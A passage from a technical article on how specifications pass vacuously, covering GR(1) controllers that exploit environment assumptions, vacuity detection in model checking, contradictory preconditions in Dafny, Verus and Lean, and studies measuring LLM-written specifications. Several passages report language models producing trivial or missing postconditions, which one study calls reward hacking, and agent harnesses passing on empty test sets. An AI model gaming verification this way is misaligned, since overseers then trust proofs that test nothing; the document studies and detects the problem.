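For now, the only guarantee is GF u, which requires the door to be unlocked infinitely often so that staff can get in. A controller can ignore it and keep the door locked from the second step on. By A2, the alarm then stays silent from the third step on, which contradicts A3. The environment then cannot satisfy both assumptions, so the implication holds even though the door is never unlocked again.

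Bloem and colleagues give an example that assumes clients send requests infinitely often but, after each request, wait for a grant before sending another. The system must guarantee that every request receives a grant in the next step. A system that never grants anything meets this specification, because the clients wait forever after the first request, which violates the assumption that requests keep arriving.

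A specification is well-separated if the system cannot force the environment to break the specification's assumptions. In *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, Maoz and Ringert (2016) developed a way to check for this and to find a minimal set of assumptions responsible for a failure. Non-well-separation was common among the 79 specifications they evaluated.

The check replaces the guarantees with an impossible goal, GF false, so the system can win only by making the environment break an assumption. If the system can win from at least one state reachable under the environment's initial and "always" assumptions, the specification is not well-separated. In the beam room example, the system wins the altered game by locking the door, so the specification fails the check.

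### What strict semantics changes

GR(1) tools often apply a stricter rule than the plain implication. Under this rule, called strict semantics, the system must keep its "always" guarantees for as long as the environment has kept its initial and "always" assumptions, even if the environment later violates an "infinitely often" assumption.

Adding G2 to the example shows the difference. Suppose the controller unlocks the door in the first step and keeps it locked from the second step on. The alarm sounds in the second step, and the locked door violates G2. The controller still wins under the plain implication, because the environment can no longer satisfy both A2 and A3, but it loses under strict semantics, because the environment had not broken A2 when the controller broke G2.

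The controller can comply by unlocking the door exactly when the alarm sounds, as in the original beam room. The door then locks in the first step without an alarm. A2 rules out an alarm in the next step, so the door stays locked in that step and, for the same reason, in every later one. GF u fails, and the controller wins under either rule. Strict semantics protects G2 but not GF u. It also doesn't help with A1, because an alarm just after a start breaks an "always" assumption and immediately releases the controller.

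### Synthesis that leaves the environment a way to comply

*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) reports that ordinary tools regularly produce controllers that exploit their assumptions. In the paper's example, a robot and a moving obstacle share a maze of six cells. The robot must visit two opposite corners infinitely often, and it has to cross the middle cells, which the obstacle could block, to get between them. The assumption is that the obstacle visits the other two corners infinitely often, so it always moves out of the way eventually.

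The researchers expected the robot to wait for the obstacle to pass and then cross. The synthesis tool slugs returned a different strategy, in which the robot moves into one of the obstacle's corners once the obstacle has left it and stays there forever. If the obstacle does not set off at once, the robot parks in the middle passage and blocks it. Either way, the robot violates the assumption that the obstacle can complete its rounds, so the specification no longer requires the robot to visit its own corners.

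Majumdar and colleagues therefore add a requirement called non-conflictingness. After any finite sequence of moves the controller allows, the environment must still be able to satisfy its "infinitely often" assumptions while the controller keeps to its strategy. In the beam room example, this rules out a controller that locks the door for good, while one that always leaves the door unlocked meets the requirement along with G2 and GF u.

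Non-conflictingness is not a property of single traces, so no temporal formula of the kind used so far can express it. For example, a strategy may allow a loop with an exit that leads to what the environment needs. If a designer removes the exit, the environment is stuck in the loop, even though the trace that stays in the loop was already possible. The inference that stricter means safer holds only if a system with fewer traces keeps every property it had, and this system loses non-conflictingness.

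A synthesis algorithm has to enforce the requirement directly. The algorithm of Majumdar and colleagues nests four repeated calculations over sets of states instead of the usual three, but its worst-case time still grows with the square of the number of states. It can also find that no suitable controller exists for a specification that an ordinary tool would accept, which leaves the engineer with more repairs to make.

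Cooperative synthesis, as Majumdar and colleagues describe it, first looks for a system that enforces both the assumptions and the guarantees. If there is none, it looks for one that meets the guarantees when the environment cooperates. Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert (2024), in *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, synthesize controllers that never prevent the environment from satisfying an assumption, and add quick tests for detecting the problem. All these methods leave the environment able to satisfy the assumptions, but they do not make a false assumption true. A non-conflicting controller for the specification with A1 may therefore still lock the door during the fire.

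### An audit of synthesized robot supervisors

In a September 2026 study of robot supervisors, Conner and colleagues compare a repair that strengthens assumptions with one that weakens a guarantee. In their model, a supervisor activates one capability at a time, such as moving or grasping, and the environment reports completion or failure in the next step. Because the environment could report failure every time, no supervisor can guarantee that the robot will reach its goal.

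One repair, System-Goal, weakens the guarantee so that the supervisor must, infinitely often, either reach the goal or have an action fail. The other, Fair-Outcome, leaves the goal unchanged and assumes GF(active → X completed) for each capability that can fail. This assumption is meant to express that repeated attempts eventually succeed.

The Fair-Outcome formula is weaker than it appears because an implication is true whenever its "if" part is false. The assumption therefore holds if the capability is inactive infinitely often. Some of the robots had to log each failure before trying again, and the capability was inactive during logging. The environment could make every attempt fail without violating the assumption, so the specification remained unrealizable.

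The natural correction is to add a memory signal, "pending", which turns on when the supervisor activates a capability and stays on until that capability reports completion. The assumption becomes GF(pending → X completed). But the supervisor controls whether the capability is retried. If it does not retry it after a failure, "pending" stays on forever, because only an active capability can report completion. The assumption is then impossible to satisfy, so the supervisor no longer has to reach its goal.

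The researchers tested these choices on a coffee maker, a river-crossing puzzle, a simulated delivery robot and a quadcopter. The coffee maker and the delivery robot each had a simpler and a more complex model, which made six comparisons. They also varied whether the specification represented the capabilities with one signal each or with a single number. Finally, they varied the order in which the specification declared the signals, because the order can affect which of several winning strategies the tool returns.

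After synthesis, an auditor program treated each strategy as a graph and checked it for violations of the rules for activating capabilities and reporting outcomes, for states with no next step, and for traps, which are cycles with no path to the goal. The table leaves out the simpler coffee maker, in which no action can fail.

| Model | System-Goal, no memory | Fair-Outcome, no memory | Fair-Outcome with "pending" |
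|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee maker with failures | passed | passed | passed |
| River crossing | passed | unrealizable | passed |
| Delivery robot, no doors | passed | unrealizable | all 44 trials failed |
| Delivery robot, with doors | passed | unrealizable (number encoding only) | failed (one trial, number encoding only) |
| Quadcopter | passed | passed | failed (one trial per encoding) |

All 44 trials for the delivery robot without doors, across both encodings and 22 signal orders, produced a strategy with a trap. In one of them, the supervisor could enter a three-state cycle in which it repeatedly activated "place item" and never moved the robot. Checking the size of the symbolic computation would not have revealed the traps, because its peak was within 6% of the peak for the corresponding System-Goal specifications.

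Conner and colleagues then added a constraint requiring that, for each capability, the supervisor infinitely often either had nothing pending or was making another attempt. They tested it on one specification for the coffee maker and one for the delivery robot. Both times, the tool returned a strategy with the same states and transitions as before, including the delivery robot's trap. The new constraint was another "infinitely often" guarantee, and the supervisor no longer had to meet any of those if it gave up on an action.

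Every strategy that failed the audit came from a specification that had also failed the well-separation check. However, the coffee maker and the river crossing failed the check with "pending" and still produced supervisors that passed the audit. Some findings arose because the check ignores the guarantees. For the delivery robot, it considered states in which the robot carried two items, which the supervisor's own rules forbid. Rewriting the assumptions about carrying items removed this finding from all seven specifications compared, without changing the strategies. Five of the seven became well-separated, but the two with Fair-Outcome and "pending" still had their traps.

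The check was usually fast, but it had not finished after 12 hours on a handwritten specification of the delivery robot with doors. The tool had taken about 65 minutes to decide that the same specification was realizable. The researchers' software reports the result of the check without blocking synthesis.

A strategy that passes the audit always has some path to the goal, but the robot may never take it. The supervisor could stay in a cycle forever without taking the exit, and the audit would not detect this. Under System-Goal, actions that keep failing also satisfy the weakened guarantee, so the supervisor is sure to reach its goal only if finitely many actions fail. The audit also does not test for non-conflictingness.

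The audit covers only the abstract strategy, not whether a sensor reports the right outcome or a motor responds in time. The researchers flew the quadcopter more than a dozen times, and when it lost track of its position, the supervisor logged the failure and landed the quadcopter as intended. They describe these flights as qualitative evidence, not as a measure of reliability. Passing the audit also depends on the goal the designer enters. The quadcopter's goal included a programmed abort, so a supervisor that aborted every mission could pass.

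## Verification that passes without testing the requirement

A design can pass model checking without its requirement being tested, much as the quadcopter supervisor could pass its audit by aborting every mission. A model checker tests a formula on a finished design together with a model of its environment. If it finds no violation, the engineer may not learn whether the design ever faced the situation the formula is about. If it never did, Premise 2 fails, because the proof has not tested the guarantee.

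In the beam room, G2 is the formula G(f → u), which requires the door to be unlocked whenever the alarm sounds. Suppose the engineer makes a modeling mistake, so that the alarm can never sound in the model. The "if" part of G2 is then false at every step of every trace, so the formula holds even for a controller that keeps the door locked forever.

Beatty and Bryant called this problem antecedent failure in *Formally Verifying a Microprocessor Using a Simulation Methodology* (1994), their paper on verifying an existing 16-bit processor. The antecedent is the "if" part of an implication. Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa widened the idea, calling a pass vacuous if any part of the formula, not only an "if" part, made no difference to the result.

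Beer and colleagues reported in 1997 that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first formal verification runs of a new hardware design, and that a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment (quoted in Gurfinkel and Chechik, *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, 2010). The 20% summarizes one laboratory's experience and is a share of specifications, not of designs or faults. It covers only first runs, when one would expect the most mistakes, so it does not show how many vacuous passes remain once engineers have finished their work.

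### How a tool detects a vacuous pass

The original algorithm of Beer and colleagues worked only for a restricted set of properties. As Purandare and Somenzi recount in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, Kupferman and Vardi then extended vacuity detection to more expressive languages and examined each formula in finer detail. In their version, the tool makes the formula harder to satisfy, one part at a time, and checks the design again:

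1. Check the original formula. If it fails, there is no pass to question.
2. Choose one occurrence of a part of the formula and count the negations that apply to it. The "if" part of an implication counts as negated once, because p → q means ¬p ∨ q.
3. Replace the chosen part with false if the number of negations is even, and with true if it is odd. This is the constant that makes the formula hardest to satisfy.
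4. Check the new formula on the same design. If it still holds, the chosen part made no difference and the pass was vacuous.

One constant is enough because no other replacement could make the formula harder to satisfy, so a design that satisfies the formula with the constant would satisfy it with any other replacement. For the same reason, the tool needs to test only individual signals. If the formula still holds when a longer part is replaced, it also holds when any signal inside that part is replaced. G(f → u) therefore needs two extra checks, one for f and one for u.

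G2, written G(f → u), requires the door to be unlocked whenever the alarm sounds. Replacing u with false gives G(f → false), which is the same as G ¬f and means that the alarm never sounds. Replacing f with true gives G u, which means that the door is always unlocked. G2 passes in all three models of the room, but the results of checking these two formulas differ between the models.

| Model of the beam room | G(f → u) | u replaced by false: G ¬f | f replaced by true: G u |
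|---|---|---|---|
| The alarm can sound, and the controller sets u = f | passes | fails | fails |
| The alarm can never sound, and the controller sets u = f | passes | passes | fails |
| The alarm can sound, and the door is always unlocked | passes | fails | passes |

In the second model, G ¬f holds, so the door is never tested. In the third, the door is open during every alarm only because it is always open. The first model satisfies G2 but neither of the stronger formulas, which is the result an engineer wants.

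Each of those failures also produces a useful trace, called an interesting witness. When G ¬f fails, the model checker returns a trace in which the alarm sounds and, because G2 holds, the door is unlocked at that moment. The trace satisfies the original formula and breaks the stronger one, which proves that the replaced part mattered. An engineer can also read it to check whether the alarm and the door behave as intended, which a "passed" result alone doesn't show.

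Commercial model checkers now run vacuity checks as a standard step after a successful verification, according to *Bounded Loops* (2026). These checks are now also relevant to language models, which write many of the assertions, or embedded formulas, that engineers verify in hardware designs. *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation* (2026) lists "if" parts that never become true, over-constrained environments and mismatched signal names among the causes of vacuous proofs. It proposes counting vacuous proofs as a measure of quality and returning the affected assertions to a language model for repair. *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (2026) likewise treats generating assertions as insufficient without checking that they are meaningful.

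*Bounded Loops* is mainly about software that has no such check. An agent harness is the program that runs an AI agent and decides when the agent's task is complete, often using handwritten conditions such as "every test passes". An empty set of tests would satisfy this condition, just as a room without an alarm satisfies G2. Without a model checker, nothing detects the problem automatically, and the paper observes that it recurs unnoticed.

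### How a stricter rule can leave another rule untested

An extra rule can cause a vacuous pass even if the model of the environment is perfect. Suppose the designer of the beam room worries about radiation and adds a rule that the beam is never on (G ¬b). The specification would be unrealizable with both this rule and G3, which requires the beam to run on request, so the designer drops G3. This leaves G1, G2 and the new rule.

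G1 is G(b → ¬u), the interlock that keeps the door locked whenever the beam is on. Because u lies under one negation, the vacuity check replaces it with true. The result is G(b → false), or G ¬b, which is the rule the designer added. Every design that obeys the new rule therefore passes G1 vacuously. The engineer could have wired the interlock backwards or left it out, and G1 would still pass.

This does no harm as long as the beam stays off. The risk arises if someone later lifts the ban and relies on the earlier verification of the interlock. The records will show that G1 passed, but the design never had to lock the door in response to the beam.

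A system that meets the stricter specification still meets G1 and G2, but it loses the interesting witness for G1, a trace in which the beam runs behind a locked door. The existence of such a trace, like the non-conflictingness that Majumdar and colleagues require, is a property of the system's whole set of traces, and removing traces can destroy it.

A system that never acts satisfies any specification made up entirely of prohibitions of the form G(a → c), where a is something the system does and c is a condition on doing it. Since a is always false, every prohibition holds, however many there are and however strict their conditions. Adding another prohibition can only rule out systems that act. Lamport, in *Session 9 Liveness*, gives the standard example from concurrent programming. The critical section is the part of a program that only one process may execute at a time, and an algorithm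 in which no process ever enters it satisfies this rule trivially.

A system that does nothing satisfies any safety property that only prohibits actions, but it can violate others. The newsletter Computer Things goes too far in claiming that such a system satisfies all safety properties. G2 and G3 are both safety properties, and a controller that leaves the door locked and the beam off forever violates G2 at the first alarm and G3 at the first start request without an alarm. The effect of doing nothing also depends on the hardware. If the lock opens when it receives no signal, an idle controller satisfies G2 but still violates G3.

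A specification can exclude the idle system only if it contains duties as well as prohibitions. Some duties have a deadline, as G3 does, and others are liveness properties without one. Lamport argues that a duty without a deadline is still useful, even though the program might take a billion years to fulfil it, because an algorithm that never terminates will not terminate within a billion years either. A failed liveness check is therefore informative, although a successful one does not show how long the program will take.

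Lamport's exercises also show that choosing the right duty takes care. In one, processes share a semaphore, a variable that must be free before a process can enter the critical section. The algorithm never lets two processes in at once, and whenever some process is waiting, some process gets in. But the model checker finds an execution in which one process waits forever while others enter and leave. To rule this out, the designer must require strong fairness, which means that a step that becomes possible infinitely often must eventually happen. A duty can also be too strict. Lamport argues that it would be wrong to require every process to enter the critical section infinitely often, because a process should be free to stop once it is outside.

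The usual solution is to require entry only for processes that ask for it. The requirement then becomes an implication, which can pass vacuously if no process ever asks. Gurfinkel and Chechik's standard example of a vacuous pass is the liveness property "every request is eventually followed by an acknowledgment", which holds in any system that receives no requests. Liveness requirements rule out a system that ignores requests only if the model of the environment includes requests.

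### Which vacuous passes are faults

Researchers have disagreed about what should count as vacuous, and users have found that some of the cases their tools report do not matter.

Part of the trouble comes from signals that occur more than once in a formula. Under Beer and colleagues' definition, a formula passes vacuously if some part of it could be replaced everywhere by any other formula without causing a failure. For example, the rule G(p → X p) requires p to stay on once it is on. In a design where no signal ever changes, whatever is true at one step is also true at the next, so no replacement for p can make the rule fail, and the pass counts as vacuous. Suppose the design also had a clock signal that alternates between on and off at each step and affects nothing else. Replacing p with the clock would make the rule fail, so the pass would no longer count as vacuous, although p behaves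 exactly as before.

Armoni and colleagues therefore proposed in 2003 to replace p with a new signal that can vary in any way, whether or not the design contains a similar signal. In the example, the rule with this replacement fails both with and without the clock, so both of the original rule's passes count as genuine. Gurfinkel and Chechik showed that this definition can still give unstable results in branching-time logics, which can also state that some possible future exists. Their own definition avoids this, but checking it can take doubly exponential time in the most expressive of these logics. An ordinary model checker is enough for several classes of formula that engineers commonly use.

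*Semantic Vacuity* (Petric Maretic, Torabi Dasthi and Basin, 2015) raises a different objection, that all of these definitions depend on how an engineer writes a formula, so two formulas with the same meaning can give different results. For example, (¬busy ∧ ack) ∨ (busy ∧ ack) means the same as ack. If the signal "busy" can be either on or off, replacing one occurrence at a time finds nothing wrong with the longer version. The definition of Armoni and colleagues, which replaces both occurrences of "busy" together, finds that "busy" makes no difference there, but the shorter version has no "busy" to test.

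Even a stable definition of vacuity may flag designs that work well. For example, an arbiter that gives each client a turn in strict rotation, whether or not the client has asked, satisfies G(r → F g). It also satisfies GF g, the stronger formula obtained by replacing r with true. The pass is vacuous because requests make no difference to the result, but rotation may be what the designer wanted.

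In *Vacuity in practice*, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues (2015) narrow the definition of vacuity to address such cases. They observe that users may wait a long time for an elaborate vacuity check and then have no interest in its results. Their alternative, temporal antecedent failure, again looks for an "if" part that never becomes true, but allows that part to extend over several steps. It does not flag the rotating arbiter, because requests do occur. The tool can read the result from the automaton it already builds for the original property, adding negligible running time, and can also explain what caused the failure.

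The beam room's assumption A1, which rules out an alarm just after a start request, shows why the extension over time is useful. If the model of the environment includes A1, G2 still passes with an interesting witness, because alarms at other times do test the door. The vacuity check asks for one witness, not one for every kind of fire. But suppose the specification also contains a rule for the excluded case:

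G(s ∧ ¬f → X(f → u))

If a start request occurs without an alarm and an alarm occurs in the next step, the door must be unlocked in that next step. The trigger is now a sequence of two events. Each can occur in the model, but the second never occurs one step after the first. Replacing u with false turns the rule into G(s ∧ ¬f → X ¬f), which is A1. The check therefore shows the engineer which assumption removed the fire from the model, but only if somebody thought to write the rule.

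Ben-David and colleagues report, from experience rather than proof, that temporal antecedent failure always indicates a problem in the model, the environment or the property. Beer and colleagues had said the same of vacuous passes in general, also from experience, before broader definitions of vacuity included cases that users dismissed.

Backup rules are a hard case for the narrower claim. Suppose the designer adds G(b ∧ f → X ¬b), which says that if the beam is on during an alarm, it must go off in the next step. In any controller that meets G1 and G2, the beam is never on during an alarm, since the door would have to be both locked and unlocked. The backup rule can therefore never be triggered, which is evidence that the first line of defence works. The warning is still useful, because the backup is meant for cases where the lock or the alarm circuit breaks, and a model in which neither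 can break cannot test it. The remedy is to keep the rule and add those failures to the model.

### Vacuity without a model

The link between G ¬b and G1 was visible before anyone had designed a controller, because it follows from the formulas alone. Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues, in *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, turn this kind of observation into a general check for use before a design exists. They start from two definitions of an inherently vacuous specification:

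- Some part of the specification can be replaced by a signal that varies freely, and the result is equivalent to the original.
- Every system that meets the specification does so vacuously.

Fisman and colleagues prove that the two definitions are equivalent, although the second looks easier to satisfy because a different part could be irrelevant in each system. If no single part is irrelevant in every system that meets the specification, then each part matters in at least one such system. These systems can be combined into one that may begin as any of them. The combined system meets the specification and every part matters in it, so it does not pass vacuously. The second definition therefore fails whenever the first does.

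One example has a rule for a busy system, G(busy → F grant), and another for an idle one, G(¬busy → F grant). Together they mean GF grant, so "busy" is irrelevant. This can happen by accident because different people often specify different modes of the same system, and each may not know what the others wrote.

Small mistakes have the same effect. A beginner who wants an error signal to stay on forever might write G(error → (error U error)), where p U q means that q eventually holds and p holds until then. But "error U error" is true whenever the error signal is on, so the formula is true of every trace and excludes nothing.

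Redundant rules also occur in industrial specifications. Fisman and colleagues cite an earlier study of a real hardware block with 50 formulas, in which 9 out of a set of 17 were redundant. One block cannot establish a general rate, but it shows that the number of rules is a poor measure of how strict a specification is. Maoz and Shalom (2020), in *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications*, also found that vacuities were common in published GR(1) specifications. Their tool reports a vacuity core, which locates the cause, and removing the vacuous elements sometimes made synthesis much faster.

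For reactive systems, checking for inherent vacuity is about as hard in the worst case as deciding realizability. Finding it does not always mean that something should be deleted. Fisman and colleagues note that a designer may want to keep separate rules for two modes to refine them separately later, or in case someone adds a third mode. In synthesis, they would always choose the simpler version, which gives a smaller system in less time.

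Sometimes the designer should tighten the specification. The rule G(req → F(grant₁ ∨ grant₂)) requires at least one of two grants after each request, so a system can satisfy it without ever issuing the second. A check for stronger versions that are still realizable will find G(req → F grant₁) and G(req → F grant₂). Each ignores one of the grants, so the designer probably meant neither. But seeing them may help the designer realise that every request should eventually receive both grants, and rewrite the rule as G(req → (F grant₁ ∧ F grant₂)).

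## Proofs from contradictory hypotheses

Program verifiers can pass vacuously, as model checkers can, and one extra condition is enough to cause it. Much of the recent evidence comes from Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus, which checks programs written in Rust. In both, a programmer attaches conditions to a function. Preconditions, marked "requires", are its assumptions about the inputs it accepts. Postconditions, marked "ensures", are its guarantees about the result it returns. The verifier tries to prove that the code returns a result meeting the postconditions for every input that meets the preconditions. No input can meet contradictory preconditions, so any code passes, just as any system passes under assumptions that no trace can satisfy.

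### Why anything follows from a contradiction

Suppose that P and ¬P are both given, and let Q be any statement. Since P is true, "P or Q" is true. But ¬P rules out P, so Q must be true. A contradiction therefore proves every statement, including "false".

This Dafny program shows the effect:

```
method Double(x: int) returns (y: int)
  requires x > 5 && x < 3
  ensures y == 2 * x
{ y := 0; }
```

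The postcondition requires twice the input, and the code always returns 0. Dafny has to prove, for every whole number x, that

(x > 5 ∧ x < 3) → 0 = 2x

No number is both above 5 and below 3, so the "if" part is always false and the formula is always true. Dafny would accept any other postcondition too, including "ensures false".

With only x > 5 as its precondition, the program fails verification because it should produce 12 for an input of 6 and does not. Adding x < 3 to the precondition makes it pass, because no input can satisfy both conditions and the program therefore never has to produce a correct output. Premise 2 excludes this failure.

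A verified caller would expose the mistake, because the verifier must prove that each call meets the function's preconditions, and no call that can actually run meets contradictory ones. The mistake stays hidden if nothing calls the function yet, or if the calls come from unverified code. Programs written to test language models often have no verified caller, since many existing benchmarks consist of single functions, as Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) note in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*.

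### Three different faults

Two other faults are easy to confuse with contradictory preconditions. The table shows all three in a function that should return twice its input.

| Fault | Example | What the verifier accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory preconditions | requires x > 5 && x < 3 | any code that compiles |
| Postcondition disconnected from the requirement | ensures y == y | any code that returns a number |
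| Postcondition too strong for any program | ensures y == 2 * x && y > x | nothing |

Unlike a disconnected postcondition, which constrains the result too little, a postcondition that is too strong constrains it too much. In the example, somebody forgot that doubling zero or a negative number does not make it larger. Such a postcondition resembles an unrealizable specification. Verification keeps failing, so the programmer at least learns that there is a problem.

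The repair can introduce one of the other faults. Adding "requires x > 0" is sensible if the function only receives positive numbers. But a programmer, or a language model, that adds preconditions until the verifier reports no errors may end up with a set that no input satisfies.

### What studies of machine-written specifications measure

Two computer scientists need about 220 hours to specify 50 entry-level programs by hand, according to an estimate cited in *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025). The researchers instead had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write specifications for a set of 20,000 Dafny functions and revise any attempt that Dafny rejected, for up to ten rounds. People spot-checked the final proofs but did not annotate individual functions. Filtering with a verifier removes postconditions that are too strong to satisfy. It cannot remove contradictory preconditions or disconnected postconditions,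 because both help a program pass.

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) looked for disconnected postconditions. Their test, which they call a gate, applies to systems that keep the specification and the program in separate files. It checks whether at least one of a function's postconditions mentions a predicate or function defined in the specification file.

They applied it to a system designed by Li and colleagues, which writes programs in Dafny and then converts them to Python. They rebuilt this system with Claude Opus 4.7 and generated ten solutions to each problem in three sets of coding exercises.

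| Exercises | Solutions | Accepted by Dafny | Accepted solutions with any postcondition | Accepted solutions passing the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1,640 | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 2,280 | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 10,550 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

About 98% of the accepted solutions failed the gate, mostly because they had no postcondition. The likely reason is that the worked example in the model's instructions also lacks one and relies instead on test statements that Dafny assumes to be true during verification and checks only when the program runs. In an earlier audit of the researchers' own system, about 27% of the components that Dafny had accepted failed the gate, but the paper does not include the number of accepted components.

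Neither percentage measures how often proofs are vacuous, as Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge. The gate would reject a correct function whose postcondition writes out y == 2 * x instead of naming a predicate, and it would accept a postcondition that names a predicate that is always true. It also ignores preconditions, so if the specification file defined a predicate IsDouble, the four-line program could state its postcondition as IsDouble(x, y) and pass the gate despite its contradiction.

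Passing the gate does not guarantee a good specification either. The researchers' system now enforces the gate on every component it verifies, but 124 of 1,080 fully verified solutions to one set of Rust exercises still failed hidden tests, as did 229 of 1,545 for another set. Some of these failures may come from the translation into Rust or from the tests themselves.

On the second set, the researchers also examined the specifications of 1,316 solutions that had passed both verification and the hidden tests. They checked whether the precondition was equivalent to the intended one, and whether the postcondition accepted correct outputs and rejected wrong ones. Of these solutions, 535 passed both checks. This result comes closer to measuring all three faults but does not separate them.

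In *EXVERUS*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined a dataset of programs translated from Dafny to Verus and found that many had tautological preconditions and postconditions, which are true whatever the values. They describe this as a sign of reward hacking, in which a model meets the test for success without doing the task. Unlike a contradictory precondition, which accepts no input, a tautological one accepts every input, so it cannot make a proof easier. The trivial proofs must therefore come from the postconditions. The researchers asked a language model five times whether each specification was trivial, took a majority vote, and kept 67 tasks. They do not report how many they discarded as trivial.

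Bursuc and colleagues inspected five randomly chosen verified programs for each combination of programming language and data source in their benchmark. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations of the originals. Because the sample contained only verified programs, it could not include a postcondition that no program could satisfy.

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, measured errors in both directions. They gave AI agents 581 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces and asked them to write a precondition and a postcondition for each, without writing the program. They then ran each specification on four kinds of test:

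- valid inputs, which the precondition should accept
- invalid inputs, which it should reject
- correct outputs, which the postcondition should accept
- wrong outputs, which it should reject

Many of the hardest tests came from "hacks", inputs that contestants had devised to break each other's programs. A specification counted as correct only if it passed every test. The best of six models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 77.8% of the problems, though stronger models have appeared since. Two other leading models succeeded on 57.8% and 51.1%, and three open models on 21.5% to 25.5%.

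GPT-5.3-Codex scored 57.8%. Its specifications accepted every valid input and correct output on 76.6% of the problems, so on about 19% the specification accepted everything it should but also something it should not. On most of the remaining 23%, it rejected something valid. Writing the program was often easier than writing the specification, as the model wrote a correct Python program for 153 of 187 problems where its specification was wrong.

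A contradictory precondition would fail every test with a valid input, and each problem had about 80 such tests on average. But many other mistakes would also fail some of these tests, such as requiring a list to be strictly increasing when it may contain duplicates. The success rates therefore do not measure how often the preconditions were contradictory, and neither do the figures from the other studies. Finding contradictions requires a test designed to detect them.

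### Trying to prove "false"

The traditional test is to check whether the verifier can prove something that should be unprovable. In the four-line program, the engineer replaces the postcondition with "ensures false" or inserts "assert false" as the first statement. The verifier can then succeed only by deriving a contradiction from the preconditions or from another assumption it is using, which it does immediately for Double.

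If the attempt fails, the preconditions may still be contradictory. Suppose a function requires all of the following:

- The list is not empty.
- Every item in the list is greater than 5.
- Every item in the list is less than 3.

To find the contradiction, the verifier has to apply both rules to the same item. Verifiers usually apply a rule about "every item" only to items that the formulas already mention, since there are too many to try. At the start of the function, the formulas don't mention any item yet, so the proof of "false" can fail. If the code then reads the first item, the verifier applies both rules to it, finds the contradiction and accepts any postcondition.

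Engineers can therefore repeat the test at later points in the code. A proof of "false" there is harder to interpret, because "false" is also provable at any point the program can never reach, such as a branch for an error that cannot occur.

Dafny and Verus rely on an automatic solver to search for values that would break the proof. Yang and colleagues point out that such solvers are incomplete for formulas containing "for all" and "there exists", and often run out of time or return "unknown". In one of their examples, a short function that finds the largest number in a list became a 7,083-line query, and the solver returned "unknown".

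A better solver would not remove the difficulty entirely. A precondition could require positive whole numbers a, b and c and a whole-number exponent n above 2 such that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. This precondition is contradictory because Fermat's Last Theorem says no such numbers exist, but mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove the theorem. If preconditions can include addition and multiplication of whole numbers, no algorithm can decide for every precondition whether some input satisfies it.

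If at least one input meets all the preconditions, they do not contradict each other. Agarwal and colleagues provide this evidence when they turn a precondition into ordinary code and run it on a valid input. A precondition that accepts this input may still reject others that it should accept.

Contradictions can also enter after the preconditions. The statement "assume(false)" makes a verifier treat "false" as true from that point on, so everything after it passes. In the Verus tasks of Bursuc and colleagues, it is a placeholder for the code the model has to write. Their software rejects any answer that still contains it or uses other known ways to bypass the proof checker. A text search can find an explicit "assume(false)", but it can't detect a conflict between two conditions that each look reasonable.

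### Replacing the goal of a finished proof

Proof assistants such as Lean can have the same problem. In Lean, a person or a language model states a theorem and supplies a proof, and the software checks every step. The theorem's hypotheses act as preconditions. If they contradict each other, any conclusion can be proved from them, and Lean will correctly accept the proof.

Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, check for this by changing the theorem after somebody has proved it:

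1. Take the finished proof and keep all its hypotheses.
2. Replace the conclusion with VacQ, an opaque statement about which Lean knows nothing.
3. Run the same proof again.

A proof that depends on the specific conclusion should now fail. If it still compiles, it would have worked for any conclusion, most likely because it derived "false" from the hypotheses.

The case that led to this check came from a project to translate the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a reference work published by the US standards institute NIST, into Lean. Entry 7.13.5 concerns the Fresnel integral C(z), the integral of cos(πt²/2) from 0 to z. The function has infinitely many zeros z = x + iy with x and y both positive. The library arranges them in order of increasing absolute value and gives approximations for the n-th zero when n is large. For the imaginary part, the leading term is

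yₙ ≈ α / (2λ), where λ = √(4n − 1) and α = (2/π) ln(πλ).

The Lean version took a sequence z₀, z₁, z₂, … and made four assumptions about it:

- Every number in the sequence is a zero of C.
- Every number has a positive real part and a positive imaginary part.
- The real parts strictly increase along the sequence.
- Every zero with positive real and imaginary parts appears in the sequence.

The translation had replaced absolute values with real parts in the ordering, which makes the assumptions contradictory. By the approximation above, the imaginary parts of the zeros shrink towards 0. C also has a mirror symmetry, so if x + iy is a zero, y + ix is too. Some zeros therefore have real parts arbitrarily close to 0, and one of these must have a smaller real part than z₀. The sequence has to include that zero, but it cannot, because the real parts only increase after z₀.

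Restoring absolute values in the third assumption would not remove the contradiction. A zero and its mirror image have the same absolute value, so a strict ordering by absolute value also conflicts with the requirement to include every zero.

The proof compiled, and language models judged the Lean statement faithful to the original. Mei and Douglas found the contradiction when they reviewed the proof. When they later compared methods, only the replacement check flagged the statement. Since they built the check in response to this case, its success here does not show how well it finds contradictions elsewhere.

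The rest of their evidence is mixed. They planted impossible hypotheses in 20 other statements. The language-model judges detected all or nearly all of these, while the replacement check detected none, probably because the altered statements had no finished proofs to rerun. The check also misses a contradiction that the proof does not use. If a proof reaches its conclusion by legitimate steps, it will fail when VacQ replaces the conclusion, even if two of the hypotheses conflict.

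The vacuity checks also raised many false alarms. Of the 39 statements they flagged in three outside datasets, 21 were fine. Two of those datasets contained no proofs, so for those Mei and Douglas could test only whether a trivial method could prove the statement, and such a method can also prove a good identity.

Language-model judges have blind spots of their own, including for conclusions that are too strong. One statement in a published dataset concerned functions f that are smooth in a suitable sense on the unit disk, with f(0) ≠ 0. It claimed that a single constant C satisfies

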